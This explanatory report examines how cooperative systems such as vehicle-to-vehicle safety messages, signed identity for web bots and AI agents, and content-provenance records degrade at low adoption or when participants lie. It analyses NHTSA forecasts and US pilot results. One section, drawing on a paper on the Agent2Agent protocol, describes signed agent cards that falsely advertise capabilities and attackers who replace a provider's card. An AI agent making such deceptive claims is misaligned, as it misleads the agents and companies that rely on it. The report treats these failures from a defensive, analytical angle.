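# How cooperative AI infrastructure degrades when participants opt out or lie: vehicle messages, agent identity and content provenance

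## Three systems that depend on others taking part

In a cooperative system, each party's benefit depends on others sending, carrying or honouring a signal. For example, a radio that broadcasts a car's position helps nobody until a second car has a radio to receive it, whereas an airbag works for the driver who bought it whatever other drivers have bought.

Three systems of this kind have developed in separate industries: safety messages between vehicles, proof of identity for the crawlers and AI agents that visit websites, and signed records of where pictures, video and sound came from. In each, a party makes a claim about itself or its work, and a stranger acts on it, often within a fraction of a second and with little other information. Coverage is the share of vehicles, requests or files that carry the signal. A non-participant is a party that sends no signal, whether by choice, because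 of the cost, because its equipment is old or because it has never heard of the system.

### A car, an agent and a photograph

A building at the corner of a crossroads can hide a van on the side street that is coming too fast to stop. An approaching driver cannot see the van, and the car's cameras and radar cannot detect it either, because they need a clear line of sight. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had this sort of crash in mind when it proposed in 2016 to require radios in all new light vehicles. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), the cost-benefit study behind the proposal, found that the sensors then on board could not reduce intersection crashes. Under the proposal, every new car would broadcast its position (to within 1.5 metres, half the width of a lane), speed, heading and size ten times a second, over about 300 metres in every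 direction. Two vehicles that are each 100 metres from the crossing and doing 50 km/h are about 140 metres apart, within radio range, and seven seconds from meeting. That gives software in the driver's car time to calculate that the paths cross and sound a warning.

The van sends the message directly to the driver's car. AI plays only a small part because the warning is a matter of geometry. However, NHTSA expected that combining such messages with a car's own sensors would be crucial to truly self-driving vehicles. Some cars on sale already exchange simpler warnings. Electric Volvos can alert other drivers to road hazards, according to *Now your Volvo can talk to other cars* (Jervis, 2026).

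In the website case, someone tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its user's behalf, to book a table for four. The agent requests the restaurant's booking page, and the website's software must admit or refuse the request based on what it contains. Requests from a future guest's agent, a scraper that copies pages wholesale and somebody looking for a security hole can all look alike. In October 2026 The Verge reported on sites that will not cooperate with the agents that OpenAI, Meta and Google promote for booking dinners and buying shoes (excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents*, 2026). *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) attributes the blocking to security measures, to sites mistaking agents for scrapers, and to deliberate bans. Better proof of identity would help with the mistakes, but not with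 sites whose owners do not want agents at all.

The sender is the agent, together with the company that runs it. The network carries the request, often through a proxy service that filters traffic in front of the site, which is the receiver. AI is much of the reason people want the system. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that machines now make 57.4% of web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on signed requests from bots. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, covers both crawlers that collect AI training data and agents that act for users.

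In the last scene, a viewer on a social network sees a photograph of a minister beside a flooded road, apparently from a government account. The government may have published it, or someone may have made it with an image generator. The British government announced a trial of Content Credentials on its own posts in October 2026, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, because it says AI-generated fakes are getting harder to spot. Content Credentials are signed records, stored inside a media file or alongside it, of who made the file, which tools they used and what edits were made.

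IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, listed many senders of provenance records, including camera makers such as Sony and Canon, the broadcaster France Télévisions, and OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft, which put the records into pictures that their AI models generate. AI companies therefore produce many of the records as well as the AI-generated pictures that make them necessary. The receivers are viewers and platforms. TikTok, for example, reads the records when a user uploads a file and automatically labels AI-made content.

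A vehicle message goes straight from one radio to another, but a photograph may pass through an editing program, a publisher's content system, a delivery network and two or three social platforms before anyone looks at it. Each of them has to leave its provenance record intact.

### How a stranger's claim can be checked

All three systems rely on the same few tools, which an everyday example can illustrate. Suppose a town's water company posts a notice online: "Boil tap water in Mill Street until Friday." A resident receives a copy through a neighbourhood chat group and wants to know whether the company issued it.

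The company has a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. It keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its computer uses the secret key and the text of the notice to calculate another number, the digital signature, and sends it with the notice. The resident's phone then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the notice. The check fails if anyone has changed "Mill Street" to "Hill Street" on the way. Someone without the secret key cannot, in practice, produce a signature that passes.

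But a prankster can also make a pair of keys and publish the public one under the water company's name. A certificate guards against this. It is a short statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party, valid until a set date and signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such claims before signing them. The phone accepts certificates only from authorities on a trust list, which its software supplier drew up. If the authority is not on the list, the phone treats the sender as unknown, even if the signature is mathematically valid.

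A thief then steals the laptop that holds the secret key. The company tells the authority, which withdraws the certificate, a step called revocation. From the theft until the phone receives the revocation, the thief's notices pass every check.

The three systems establish trust in a signer differently. In NHTSA's design for cars, a central body would issue certificates to each vehicle and send out lists of revoked ones, and a car would ignore any message whose sender was on the list. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body behind Content Credentials, keeps its own trust list. Its signed record also contains a mathematical fingerprint of the file, so any change to the picture invalidates the record (C2PA, 2025). The draft standard for web requests is looser. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the agent's operator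 publishes a public key at a web address, which also serves as the agent's name. No authority vouches for the operator, each site decides which addresses to welcome, and an operator with a bad reputation can drop one address and set up another. Joining is therefore easy, which helps coverage, but a site learns very little from a valid signature from an unfamiliar address.

### Five ways to fail

The simplest failure is that a party never joins. If a fifteen-year-old van behind a building has no radio, the driver's car receives nothing, just as it would from an empty street. The driver gets no warning, even though the equipment they paid for is working. NHTSA considered letting manufacturers decide whether to fit the radios and judged that this was unlikely to lead to meaningful deployment, partly because the benefit depends so heavily on other vehicles having them. With pictures, the harm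 can instead fall on the photographer who never adopted the system, because, as a World Privacy Forum report on C2PA noted, the absence of a record can itself count against a picture.

A signal can also be lost on the way to the receiver. LinkedIn is one of the few platforms that show viewers a small "cr" mark on pictures with valid Content Credentials. But IPTC pointed out that the copy LinkedIn displays no longer contains the record, so a user who saves it and loads it into a checking tool finds nothing. Such losses need not be deliberate. Platforms routinely resize and recompress pictures, and C2PA says this often removes or corrupts the record even when the picture looks unchanged. Vehicle messages survive losses far better. The proposed US rule tolerated the loss of up to one message in ten, since another follows a tenth of a second later. A picture's lost record can be recovered only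 if someone has stored a copy elsewhere and left a way to find it. To the receiver, a picture that has lost its record looks the same as one that never had a record.

A receiver can also ignore a signal that arrives intact. Most software that displays pictures does not show Content Credentials by default, and IPTC told newsrooms that viewers need a browser extension or a site that displays them. The American plan for cars would similarly have required the radios but left the warning software to the manufacturers. NHTSA counted no benefits for vehicles of the first model year because it assumed that none of them would have the software.

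Impersonation, or spoofing, occurs when an outsider poses as a participant. Every program that requests a web page can send a name for itself, called the user-agent string, and anyone can enter a well-known crawler's name there. The site may then admit the impostor, or block the real crawler for the impostor's actions, which is why the IETF charter describes both bots and websites as wanting protection. Signed requests can prevent this, since the impostor lacks the secret key, but only fully where a site stops trusting the name alone. Meunier and Major made signing optional and let each site decide how to treat unsigned requests. As long as many honest bots do not sign, a site that rejects all unsigned requests will reject those bots too, which gives sites a reason to keep accepting unsigned names that impostors can use.

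The remaining failure is the insider lie, a false claim from a party whose credentials are valid. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which AI agents find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent's operator publishes an agent card, a file that describes what the agent can do, and may sign it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) observes that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about the agent's abilities. An operator might advertise an accuracy rate that nobody ever measured, leading another company's agent to choose that agent over an honest competitor and pass it the task, possibly along with confidential material. The paper also considers an attacker who breaks into a legitimate provider's domain and replaces its card, gaining the trust the provider had earned. If the attacker also has the provider's signing key, the receiver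 cannot distinguish the replacement card from a false one issued by the provider.

Of these five failures, signatures directly address impersonation. They also expose tampering if the signature is still there to check. They cannot make an old van transmit, make a platform keep a record, or stop an insider from lying.

### Authentic and true

A signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but cryptography cannot establish whether the statement is true. Suppose a clerk at the water company misreads a laboratory report and posts "Tap water in Mill Street is safe to drink", or a manager knows the water is bad and posts it anyway. The company signs the notice with its secret key, the certificate is in date, the authority is on the trust list and nobody has revoked anything. The resident's phone correctly reports that the notice is authentic, even though the water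 is unsafe.

The people who write these standards acknowledge that a valid signature does not make a claim true. According to C2PA, Content Credentials show whether the record of a file's history is well formed, untampered with and signed by someone on a known trust list, but not whether that history is "true". For web requests, Meunier and Major similarly say that a valid signature proves that a holder of the published key signed the message, but not who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues treat the origin of an agent card and the honesty of its contents as separate properties that need different kinds of check.

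Problems arise when receivers treat a valid signature as proof that the content is true. A viewer who sees a mark on a photograph can easily take it as confirming what the photograph shows, when the software has checked only a file and a key. C2PA itself comes close to this mistake when it argues that a file with gaps in its history "can still be trusted based on the signer". That may be sensible if the signer is a careful news agency. But the trust then comes from what the viewer knows of the agency's record, while the signature only assures the viewer that the file is the agency's.

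That assurance still lets a website recognise an agent that behaved well last week, and it gives a deceived receiver a particular key or address to stop trusting. In vehicles, a false position could trigger a warning about a car that is not there. In addition to signatures, NHTSA proposed misbehaviour detection, in which cars would report suspect messages so that the issuing body could revoke the sender's certificates. This revocation happens only after the lie, and only if a receiver notices that the message does not match what is on the road.

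## How the benefit depends on the share that takes part

How often a vehicle's radio can warn the driver who bought it depends on the share of vehicles that have one, and the calculation changes with the number of parties that must take part.

### One party, two parties, several stages

Suppose 10% of cars carry a safety device and are spread evenly through traffic. If the device works alone, as automatic emergency braking does, the driver who needs it has it in 10% of dangerous moments. If it works only when both cars have it, it can help in just 1% of encounters, because the first car has it in 10% of them and the second car has it in a tenth of those. In general, at coverage p, the device can help in a share p of encounters if one particular car must have it, and p² if both must.

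The share of encounters that are between two participants is the square of coverage, so it rises slowly at first and faster later. It is 25% at 50% coverage and 81% at 90%, and it reaches half at about 71%. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds three percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds seventeen, because each newcomer can exchange messages only with those who have already joined.

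*Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) covers the one-sided case, in which a vehicle's system protects pedestrians and cyclists whether or not other vehicles have it. It estimates the benefit by multiplying the largest possible benefit by the share of vehicles that have the system and the share of drivers who leave it switched on.

The two parties need not come from the same population. A signed web request is useful only if the agent signs and the site checks. If 40% of agents' requests carried signatures, and a tenth of all requests went to sites that check them, the signature would do its job in 4% of requests, provided the two shares are unrelated. (These figures are invented.)

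When a signal has to pass through several stages, the shares that take part at each stage multiply. Suppose half of all cameras attach a signed record to news photographs, 80% of publishers' systems keep it, and half of the platforms show it to viewers. Viewers then see a record on 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% of photographs, even though no stage has a share below half. If every camera signed, the result would still be only 40%, and if any stage always discarded the record, it would be zero. The calculation is exact only if each share counts just the photographs that still had a record after the previous stage. Photographers who sign may well work for publishers whose systems keep the record, and the real result would then be better than the averages suggest. These numbers are illustrative, and measured losses for media files differ a good deal from them.

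### A forecast for American cars

NHTSA estimated the benefits of its proposed mandate year by year. The mandate would have required a vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio in half of new cars in the first year, three-quarters in the second and all of them from the third. The agency counted benefits from two warning apps that use the radio. The intersection app warns of a car coming from the side, and the left-turn app warns a turning driver of an oncoming car. Since manufacturers could leave the apps out, the agency expected them in none of the first year's new cars, 40% of the fifth year's and all of the eighth year's.

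A is the share of cars on the road that have a radio and the apps, and N is the share that have only a radio. In an intersection crash, a warning to either driver may be enough, so one car must have the app and the other must have at least a radio. Both cars have the app in A² of encounters. One has the app and the other only a radio in 2AN, since either car can be the one with the app. A warning is therefore possible in A² + 2AN of encounters.

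The left-turn app helps only the turning driver. That driver's car must have the app and the oncoming car must have a radio of either kind, which gives A × (A + N), or A² + AN.

In year 5, NHTSA expected 27.4% of cars to have radios and 5.2% to have apps, so N is 22.2%. The intersection formula gives 0.27% + 2.31% = 2.58%. The left-turn formula gives 1.42%, which NHTSA's table shows as 1.43% because it adds rounded figures for passenger cars and light trucks. The table below gives NHTSA's projections for selected years, including the crashes it expected the two apps to prevent.

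| Year of the mandate | Cars with a radio | Cars with radio and apps | Encounters open to an intersection warning | Encounters open to a left-turn warning | Crashes prevented in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.4% | 5.2% | 2.58% | 1.43% | 10,094 to 13,763 |
| 10 | 55.8% | 33.7% | 26.21% | 18.77% | 107,120 to 147,615 |
| 14 | 73.9% | 56.0% | 51.41% | 41.36% | 215,016 to 297,890 |
| 20 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 81.57% | 73.74% | 349,914 to 487,561 |
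| Full adoption | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 439,000 to 615,000 |

The intersection rate passes 50% only in year 14, and the left-turn rate in year 16. In year 5, with a radio in more than a quarter of all cars, the mandate would have prevented about 2.3% of the crashes it could prevent at full adoption. Full adoption was about 43 years away. Even a strict rule for new cars changes the fleet slowly, because Americans buy about 16 million light vehicles a year and have about 240 million on the road.

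In year 5, nine-tenths of the intersection rate comes from the formula's 2AN term, in which one of the two cars has a radio but no app. Such a car cannot warn its own driver, but other cars can detect it. If every car with a radio had also had the apps, the rate would have been 27.4% squared, or 7.5%, nearly three times as high. The agency estimated that an app would cost about one dollar and the radio roughly $250 to $350. A large part of the early shortfall therefore came from cars lacking the apps, the cheapest component, which the main proposal left optional.

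These figures are all forecasts for a rule that never took effect. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications*, 2023), and no fleet has followed the adoption schedule. The crash figures also depend on computer simulations of how well the apps work, which put the intersection app's effectiveness at 43% to 56% and the left-turn app's at 37% to 63%. The communication rates are more reliable because they depend only on the adoption schedule, sales and scrappage figures, and the assumption that cars meet at random.

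### The square law in simulated and recorded traffic

Counting pairs is a simplification because traffic contains queues. In *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025) simulated a motorway with cars averaging 130 km/h, made one car brake hard, and examined the collisions behind it. They compared on-board sensors (driver-assistance systems, or ADAS) with V2X, radio messages between vehicles and their surroundings. Detection by sensors grew roughly in proportion to the share of cars equipped, and detection by radio grew roughly with the square of that share. Collisions fell by half when 66% of cars had sensors, 55% had radios, or 45% had both.

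The square of 55% is only 30%, so radios did better than a count of pairs would suggest. A sensor detects only the car directly ahead, whereas a radio can receive a warning from a braking car two or more places ahead, so each driver has several possible senders. A driver who brakes early also reduces the delay that builds up for the drivers behind. The simulation favored both technologies by giving every driver with equipment a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, against 2.5 seconds for everyone else. Real drivers will sometimes ignore or distrust a warning.

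Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, instead used recorded traffic, including junctions in four Chinese cities. They chose cars at random to be connected and let them share everything their sensors detected, without delay. They then scored risk by how long road users stayed hidden from one another, giving more weight to those that were nearby and approaching fast. The next table shows how much of the risk between vehicles disappeared at two of the junctions for the worst-affected tenth of road users, beside the square of coverage.

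| Coverage | Square of coverage | Risk removed, Tianjin | Risk removed, Changchun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 15% | 8% |
| 50% | 25% | 35% | 18% |
| 75% | 56% | 63% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 78% | 58% |

In Tianjin, the benefit is fairly close to the square of the share taking part. In Changchun, where traffic is denser, it falls well short of the square when the share is 50% or more. The risk score rates each road user by the single most dangerous party it is exposed to, so one car outside the network can keep the score high. At a merging lane in data from Waymo, the self-driving car company, a quarter of the risk remained even at full coverage because some vehicles were hidden from every participant.

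Wang and colleagues also tried a variant in which connected cars send warnings to all cars, including those that cannot send anything themselves, which makes the system closer to one-sided. At 25% coverage this variant removed more risk than the two-way system did at 75%, and by 50% it had achieved nearly all its possible benefit. Simple arithmetic predicts a benefit of only 25% for the variant at 25% coverage, against 56% for the two-way system at 75%. The variant presumably does better than predicted because a connected car in this model reports every vehicle its sensors detect as well as its own position. The scheme assumes that ordinary cars can receive a broadcast.

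### Early buyers and critical mass

An early participant pays the full price for a small part of the benefit. The size of that part depends on how credit is divided when cars of different ages avoid a crash together, and NHTSA calculated it in two ways. Suppose a 2022 car and a 2030 car avoid a crash by exchanging messages. Under the "free-rider" method, all the credit goes to the 2030 car, since the crash would have happened if nobody had bought it. The older car is the free rider because it gains from the later purchase. Under the "no free-rider" method, the two cars share the credit, on the ground that the mandate guarantees the later purchase.

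The choice of method greatly changes the estimate for the first cars. Over their lifetimes, the cars sold in 2022 would have prevented 271 to 369 crashes by the free-rider method and 4,006 to 5,506 by the other, with future crashes discounted at 3% a year. Even by the higher estimate, the 12.3 million radio-equipped cars sold that year would have brought at most $659 million in benefits for at least $3.05 billion in costs, or about $54 in benefits and $249 in costs per car. Benefits would have exceeded costs only from the 2024 model year on the most favourable assumptions, and from 2026 on the least favourable.

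By 2050 the free-rider count becomes the higher of the two, because it gives the newest cars credit for every encounter with the older cars around them.

Nationally, costs would have exceeded benefits in each of the first six years. On the agency's timetable, the accumulated shortfall would have reached $13 billion to $20 billion by the end of 2026, and the programme would have broken even between 2029 and 2031. These figures also use the 3% discount rate.

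A mandate makes people accept that early loss. Without one, each buyer decides whether to accept it, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), the text of the proposed rule, explains why many would not. A purchase makes other owners safer, but the buyer gets nothing for that, an effect economists call a network externality. The buyer's own gain depends on others buying too, so people who doubt that others will buy have good reason to hold back, which keeps the number of buyers low. This was one reason the agency doubted that voluntary purchases would ever reach a critical mass of vehicles.

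Suppose a radio costs a car buyer $250, which is close to the agency's estimate, and would be worth $1,000 to the buyer if every other car had one, which is an invented figure. If the value rises in proportion to the share of other cars with radios, the purchase is worthwhile only when the buyer expects that share to average more than 25% over the life of the car. In this rough model, 25% is the critical mass. Below it, buyers have no reason to buy and coverage drifts back towards zero, while above it each purchase makes the next one more attractive. The same product can therefore fail in one country and become universal in another, depending on where coverage starts and what people expect. A lower price reduces the threshold, and so do features that work without other equipped cars.

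Lucas-Estañ and colleagues saw significant gains from adding radios to sensors once 20% to 30% of cars had radios, while Wang and colleagues put the level needed for a substantial benefit at 75% to 90%. The estimates differ partly because the two groups measured different dangers. They also differ because the square of coverage rises smoothly, so a threshold on that curve mostly reflects how much benefit a researcher counts as substantial. By contrast, the buyer's threshold in the model above is a real tipping point, and it depends on price and expectations as much as on safety.

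Slow growth also gives competing technologies time to prevent the same crashes. NHTSA sketched what would happen if fully automated cars that never caused a crash came onto the market. If such a car is to blame in half of the crashes it would otherwise have with an ordinary car, the share of crashes prevented is P² + P(1 − P) = P, where P is the automated share of the fleet. The benefit starts with the first car because it doesn't depend on other cars taking part. By 2041, in the faster of two adoption scenarios, automated cars would have removed half of the crashes that the apps address, just as the intersection rate reached 85%. The agency called both scenarios purely hypothetical and the assumption of perfect cars very generous, but the example shows that a network that needs twenty years to mature can lose much of its purpose in that time.

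*Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that wider adoption of vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messaging can raise the accident rate. Drivers with V2V choose how recklessly to drive and can take into account whether a hazard warning is showing. The increase occurs only in two regions of the model, and only if the system issues warnings with a fixed probability. If the designer instead chooses the best warning probability for each level of adoption, accidents never rise as more drivers join. The result is purely theoretical, but it is a reason to adjust the warning policy as coverage grows.

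### Fleets and corridors

NHTSA's formula treats every car as equally likely to meet every other. The agency did not examine differences between regions, or between how people drive old and new cars, because it did not expect them to change the national rate. That expectation is somewhat doubtful, because by NHTSA's own figures a passenger car covers 14,857 miles in its first year and 10,923 in its tenth. New cars therefore make up a larger share of traffic than of the fleet, so in the early years the true rate would have been somewhat higher than the forecast.

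Geography could matter more. Suppose again that 10% of a country's cars have radios. If those cars are spread evenly, both cars have radios in 1% of encounters. Now suppose they are all in a few towns that hold a fifth of the country's cars, so that half of the cars there have radios. Both cars then have radios in 25% of encounters in those towns and 5% of encounters nationwide, five times the share under even spread. The share of encounters in which both cars have radios is the square of local coverage, so uneven coverage always gives a higher national figure than the same number of radios spread evenly. At the extreme, trucks that meet only one another on a closed site could have full coverage within a week.

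Pilot projects deliberately concentrate equipped vehicles on a few roads so that they meet more often. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, organisers put radios into about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses and chose 73 lane-miles of road that most participants used to commute. According to Roads & Bridges' *CONNECTED VEHICLES*, they wanted as many encounters as possible so that researchers would have enough data. New York City equipped 3,000 vehicles from city fleets that often drove in three small areas, including a 1.6-mile stretch of Flatbush Avenue in Brooklyn, according to USDOT's *Piloting Connected Vehicle Technology in New York City's Dense Urban Setting*. In Tampa, organisers recruited drivers who used a single expressway, and Automotive Fleet reported 150,000 interactions with connected vehicles in one phase of the project.

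On 402 miles of Interstate 80 in Wyoming, by contrast, about 325 vehicles had radios, nearly 170 of them heavy trucks that used the road regularly, according to USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2024). Even if all of them had been on the road at once and evenly spaced, they would have been more than a mile apart, several times the 300-metre range that the American proposal assumed. Most direct exchanges must therefore have been between trucks that happened to travel close together.

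These projects can show that the equipment works, and they can collect warnings quickly enough to study. Their encounter rates do not apply to a whole country with the same share of equipped cars, because organisers picked the drivers and roads to raise those rates. Concentrating participants also helps only when they meet one another. A New York fleet vehicle still shared Flatbush Avenue with thousands of cars that had no radio and could not receive its warnings.

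Roadside radios that broadcast constantly solve part of the problem, because a car with a radio can receive their messages even if no other car has one. New York also installed 450 of these units along its streets, and Ann Arbor had them at 21 signalised junctions. The benefit from their messages grows in proportion to the share of cars with radios, starting with the first car.

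## Vehicle messages when few cars have them

The share of encounters in which a warning is possible is the square of the share of cars equipped to exchange messages. Whether the driver then gets a useful warning depends on the radios, the positioning and the software, and American pilot projects had trouble with all three.

### From message to warning

An equipped vehicle broadcasts a basic safety message ten times a second, giving its position, speed, heading, size and brake status. The message is not addressed to a particular recipient, so any equipped vehicle in range can use it, even in bad weather.

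When the message comes from the hidden van at the crossroads, the driver's car checks the signature, extends both vehicles' paths to find where they cross, and divides each vehicle's distance from that point by its speed. Both are 100 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, so they will arrive in about 7.2 seconds and collide unless one of them slows down. The car repeats the calculation with each new message, and the predicted collision disappears if the van starts to brake.

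The software should not sound an alarm at once, because most drivers approaching a junction are about to slow down anyway, and people learn to ignore needless alarms. But a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 21 metres in that time, and a car braking hard needs about 14 more to stop. The alarm must therefore sound no later than about 35 metres, or 2.5 seconds, before the crossing. These figures rest on textbook assumptions, not the settings of any product. That timing leaves the software nearly five seconds, and more than 40 messages, to decide whether to warn the driver.

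Other warnings use the same data. When a car brakes hard, it broadcasts the event, and each car that receives the message calculates whether the braking is relevant to its own driver. A lane-change warning sounds if another equipped car is in the blind spot or soon will be. A red-light warning needs only one equipped car and a roadside radio, which broadcasts the layout of the junction and the timing of its signals. The car combines this with its own speed and acceleration to calculate whether it is about to cross on red.

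Vehicle messages depend on accurate positions. A lane is about three metres wide, so an error of that size puts a car in the wrong lane. Tall buildings make satellite positioning worse, and USDOT notes that the American technical standard requires a vehicle to stop transmitting when it loses its satellite fix. An owner who has bought the equipment then stops participating without knowing it. In Manhattan, vehicles would have lost their fix far too often, so New York's suppliers had to add inertial sensors, street maps, data from the vehicle itself and bearings from roadside radios. In Wyoming, trailers blocked the antennas on the roofs of truck cabs, and vehicles following in the radio shadow received nothing until engineers moved the antennas to the side mirrors.

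If the van sends no messages, for whatever reason, the driver's car has no data from it to use in its calculations. The car's software cannot tell that a vehicle is missing, because it has no list of the vehicles that should be there. The car must rely on its own cameras and radar, which cannot detect the van while a building hides it. An older car with an add-on radio may not have these sensors, so the driver would have to spot the van unaided.

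### What three American pilots measured

In September 2015 the US Department of Transportation chose New York City, Tampa and Wyoming to test the equipment in real traffic, with $45 million between them. In the first months of 2021 the devices in New York's fleet ran in silent mode, with the software working but drivers hearing no warnings. From June to December, one group of vehicles gave warnings while a control group stayed silent, so that analysts could separate the effect of the warnings from changes in traffic that affected everyone.

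The Texas A&M Transportation Institute independently evaluated the effect on traffic. The finding on intersection warnings and the New York collision figures in the table below come from its report, *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation Mobility Impact Assessment* (Balke and Simek, 2022), though the city's own team calculated the collision figures. The other figures come from USDOT.

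| Warning | Site | What the driver's car needs besides its own radio | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | New York | Roadside radio | 41% less red-light running |
| Speed on a curve | New York | Roadside radio | Average speed down 8.75 mph |
| Lane change | New York | Another equipped vehicle | Rate of unsafe lane changes down 46% |
| Car ahead too close | New York | Another equipped vehicle | Rear-end collisions down about 5% |
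| Hard braking ahead | New York | Another equipped vehicle | Rear-end collisions down about 9% |
| Car crossing at a junction | New York | Another equipped vehicle | Too few cases to judge |
| Wrong-way entry | Tampa | Roadside radio | 14 drivers correctly warned |
| Work zone or winter weather | Wyoming | Alerts from the highway department | Half of warned drivers slowed down |
| Car ahead too close | Wyoming | Another equipped vehicle | Drivers slowed within 3 seconds in 85% of cases |

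In New York, speeding alerts and warnings about the car ahead made up more than three-quarters of all alerts, and drivers tended to slow down after hearing one. The speeding alert went off at any speed over the limit, so it could sound often.

The evidence on crashes is weaker. The city reported that after blind-spot and lane-change warnings went live, sideswipe collisions that only damaged property fell by 15% and those that injured someone fell by 1.5%. Balke and Simek repeated the city's collision figures but found no evidence that the warnings were directly responsible. The city's plan for winding up the project, *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3 Comprehensive Transition Plan* (Talas, Rausch and colleagues, 2021), lists the blind-spot warning as disabled because it gave too many false alerts in heavy traffic. The warning kept recording events while disabled, and the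 team had not found out why. Some of the fall in sideswipes therefore came when one of the two warnings credited with it may have been off.

The city counted 152 fewer likely red-light violations per 1,000 events after the warnings began, but could not link the drop to the warnings. Balke and Simek found little evidence of a significant effect on traffic flow, which they attributed mainly to the project's purpose of preventing crashes. Their assessment was largely qualitative because it relied on data the city had collected.

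Tampa put radios in about 1,000 cars, seven buses and eight streetcars. Its estimates of the benefits deserve some caution. One is that warnings about slow traffic at the end of an expressway ramp cut the travel-time index (peak travel time divided by off-peak travel time) by 30%. That would lower an index of 1.5 to 1.05, removing almost all of the rush-hour delay, which is a large effect to attribute to warnings in about 1,000 cars. USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024) repeats another estimate, that pedestrian warnings prevented 21 potential crashes. A model infers potential crashes from speeds and distances, so the number depends on the thresholds the analysts chose.

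In Wyoming, the 85% figure for drivers who slowed down shows that warnings and braking went together, but not how many drivers would have braked anyway, as truckers often do when approaching a slower vehicle. The state got a firmer benefit from the data its radios collected. Equipped vehicles, including snowplows and highway patrol cars, helped raise the number of road condition reports nearly fourfold, which gave the control centre better information for its alerts to everyone. That benefit did not depend on two equipped trucks meeting.

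### How much of the shortfall was low coverage

The intersection warning shows the effect of low coverage most clearly. NHTSA's national forecast relied heavily on this application, and Talas and colleagues list it among those that worked without significant faults. But the equipped vehicles produced too few cases for the city to tell whether it affected crashes. The city's team concluded that even 3,000 vehicles were not enough to evaluate some of the applications. The choice of roads probably contributed too, because the warning is meant mostly for junctions with stop signs or no controls, and the streets chosen in Manhattan mostly have traffic lights.

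The choice of vehicles made low coverage worse. New York had planned to equip taxis, which run day and night and cover more than 200 miles a day on average, but it used its own fleet instead after the market for hired cars changed. Government vehicles spend far less time on the road, so the same number of radios produced fewer encounters than taxis would have. The delivery company UPS, an early partner, had also dropped out before deployment.

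The pandemic also changed how New Yorkers travelled and delayed installation, so only about 2,150 vehicles had the equipment when the silent period began in January 2021. The fleet did not reach its full size until 17 August, with less than five months of the test left. Like low coverage, the delay shrank the sample, but more buyers would not have fixed it.

Immature equipment was another cause. For *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation Program Assessment*, Seymour, Simek and colleagues (2022) interviewed people from all three pilots, most of whom acknowledged problems with the radios, the on-board units or the applications. New York's team found that some applications were less mature than advertised. A phone app to guide blind pedestrians across junctions could not locate its users accurately enough for a proper evaluation, although 83% of the pedestrians surveyed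 felt safer with it. Tampa had interference from an amateur radio operator, whose signals made the project's radios treat the channel as busy and slowed data uploads by up to half until the state ordered the operator off the channel.

All of these faults would remain if every car were equipped. They would appear in every encounter instead of a few, and a blind-spot warning that gives false alarms in heavy traffic would probably give more of them with more equipped cars nearby.

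### Two radio standards and an abandoned mandate

New York City began shutting down its system on 4 January 2022 to certify that it no longer used radio frequencies that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had reassigned to other users.

The pilots and NHTSA's proposed mandate both relied on dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. The proposal, published in January 2017, allowed other technologies only if they could exchange messages with DSRC radios. A competitor based on mobile phone technology, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), then gained ground. Its radios can also send messages to one another without a phone mast. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2021) describes C-V2X as incompatible with DSRC.

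With two incompatible standards, a car with a working radio can be unable to communicate with half of the other equipped cars. Suppose 20% of cars have radios. If all of them use one standard, two cars that meet can communicate 4% of the time. If half use each standard, the figure is 1% for each, or 2% in total. The same money buys half the benefit, and buyers who fear picking the losing standard have a further reason to wait.

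The government was slow to choose a technology for vehicle messages. *Practical Considerations for Deployers of V2X* (2021), a guide for road authorities, recounts a national debate in which the transport department stayed neutral while the cable industry and some wireless firms lobbied the FCC for more Wi-Fi spectrum. In November 2020 the FCC gave 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi. It kept 30 for transport and required transport users to move to C-V2X. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

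NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023. The agency gave two reasons in its Federal Register notice: the arrival of a new communications protocol and the FCC's changes to the band. The technical requirements and expected safety gains were all based on DSRC, and the agency concluded that it could not reasonably revise the rule at that point. It still described the technology as having "tremendous promise" and did not dispute its own forecast of benefits. Most of the organisations that commented, including carmakers and suppliers, broadly supported a mandate. Most of the individual citizens who commented were worried about hacking, privacy or the supposed health effects of radio waves.

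In August 2024 the transport department published a deployment plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, in place of the mandate. Leading road authorities would start operating by 2028, more would join by 2031, and a secure, nationwide system would be running by 2036. These targets are not legally binding and have no dedicated federal funding. The plan therefore leaves carmakers with the critical-mass problem that NHTSA identified in 2017.

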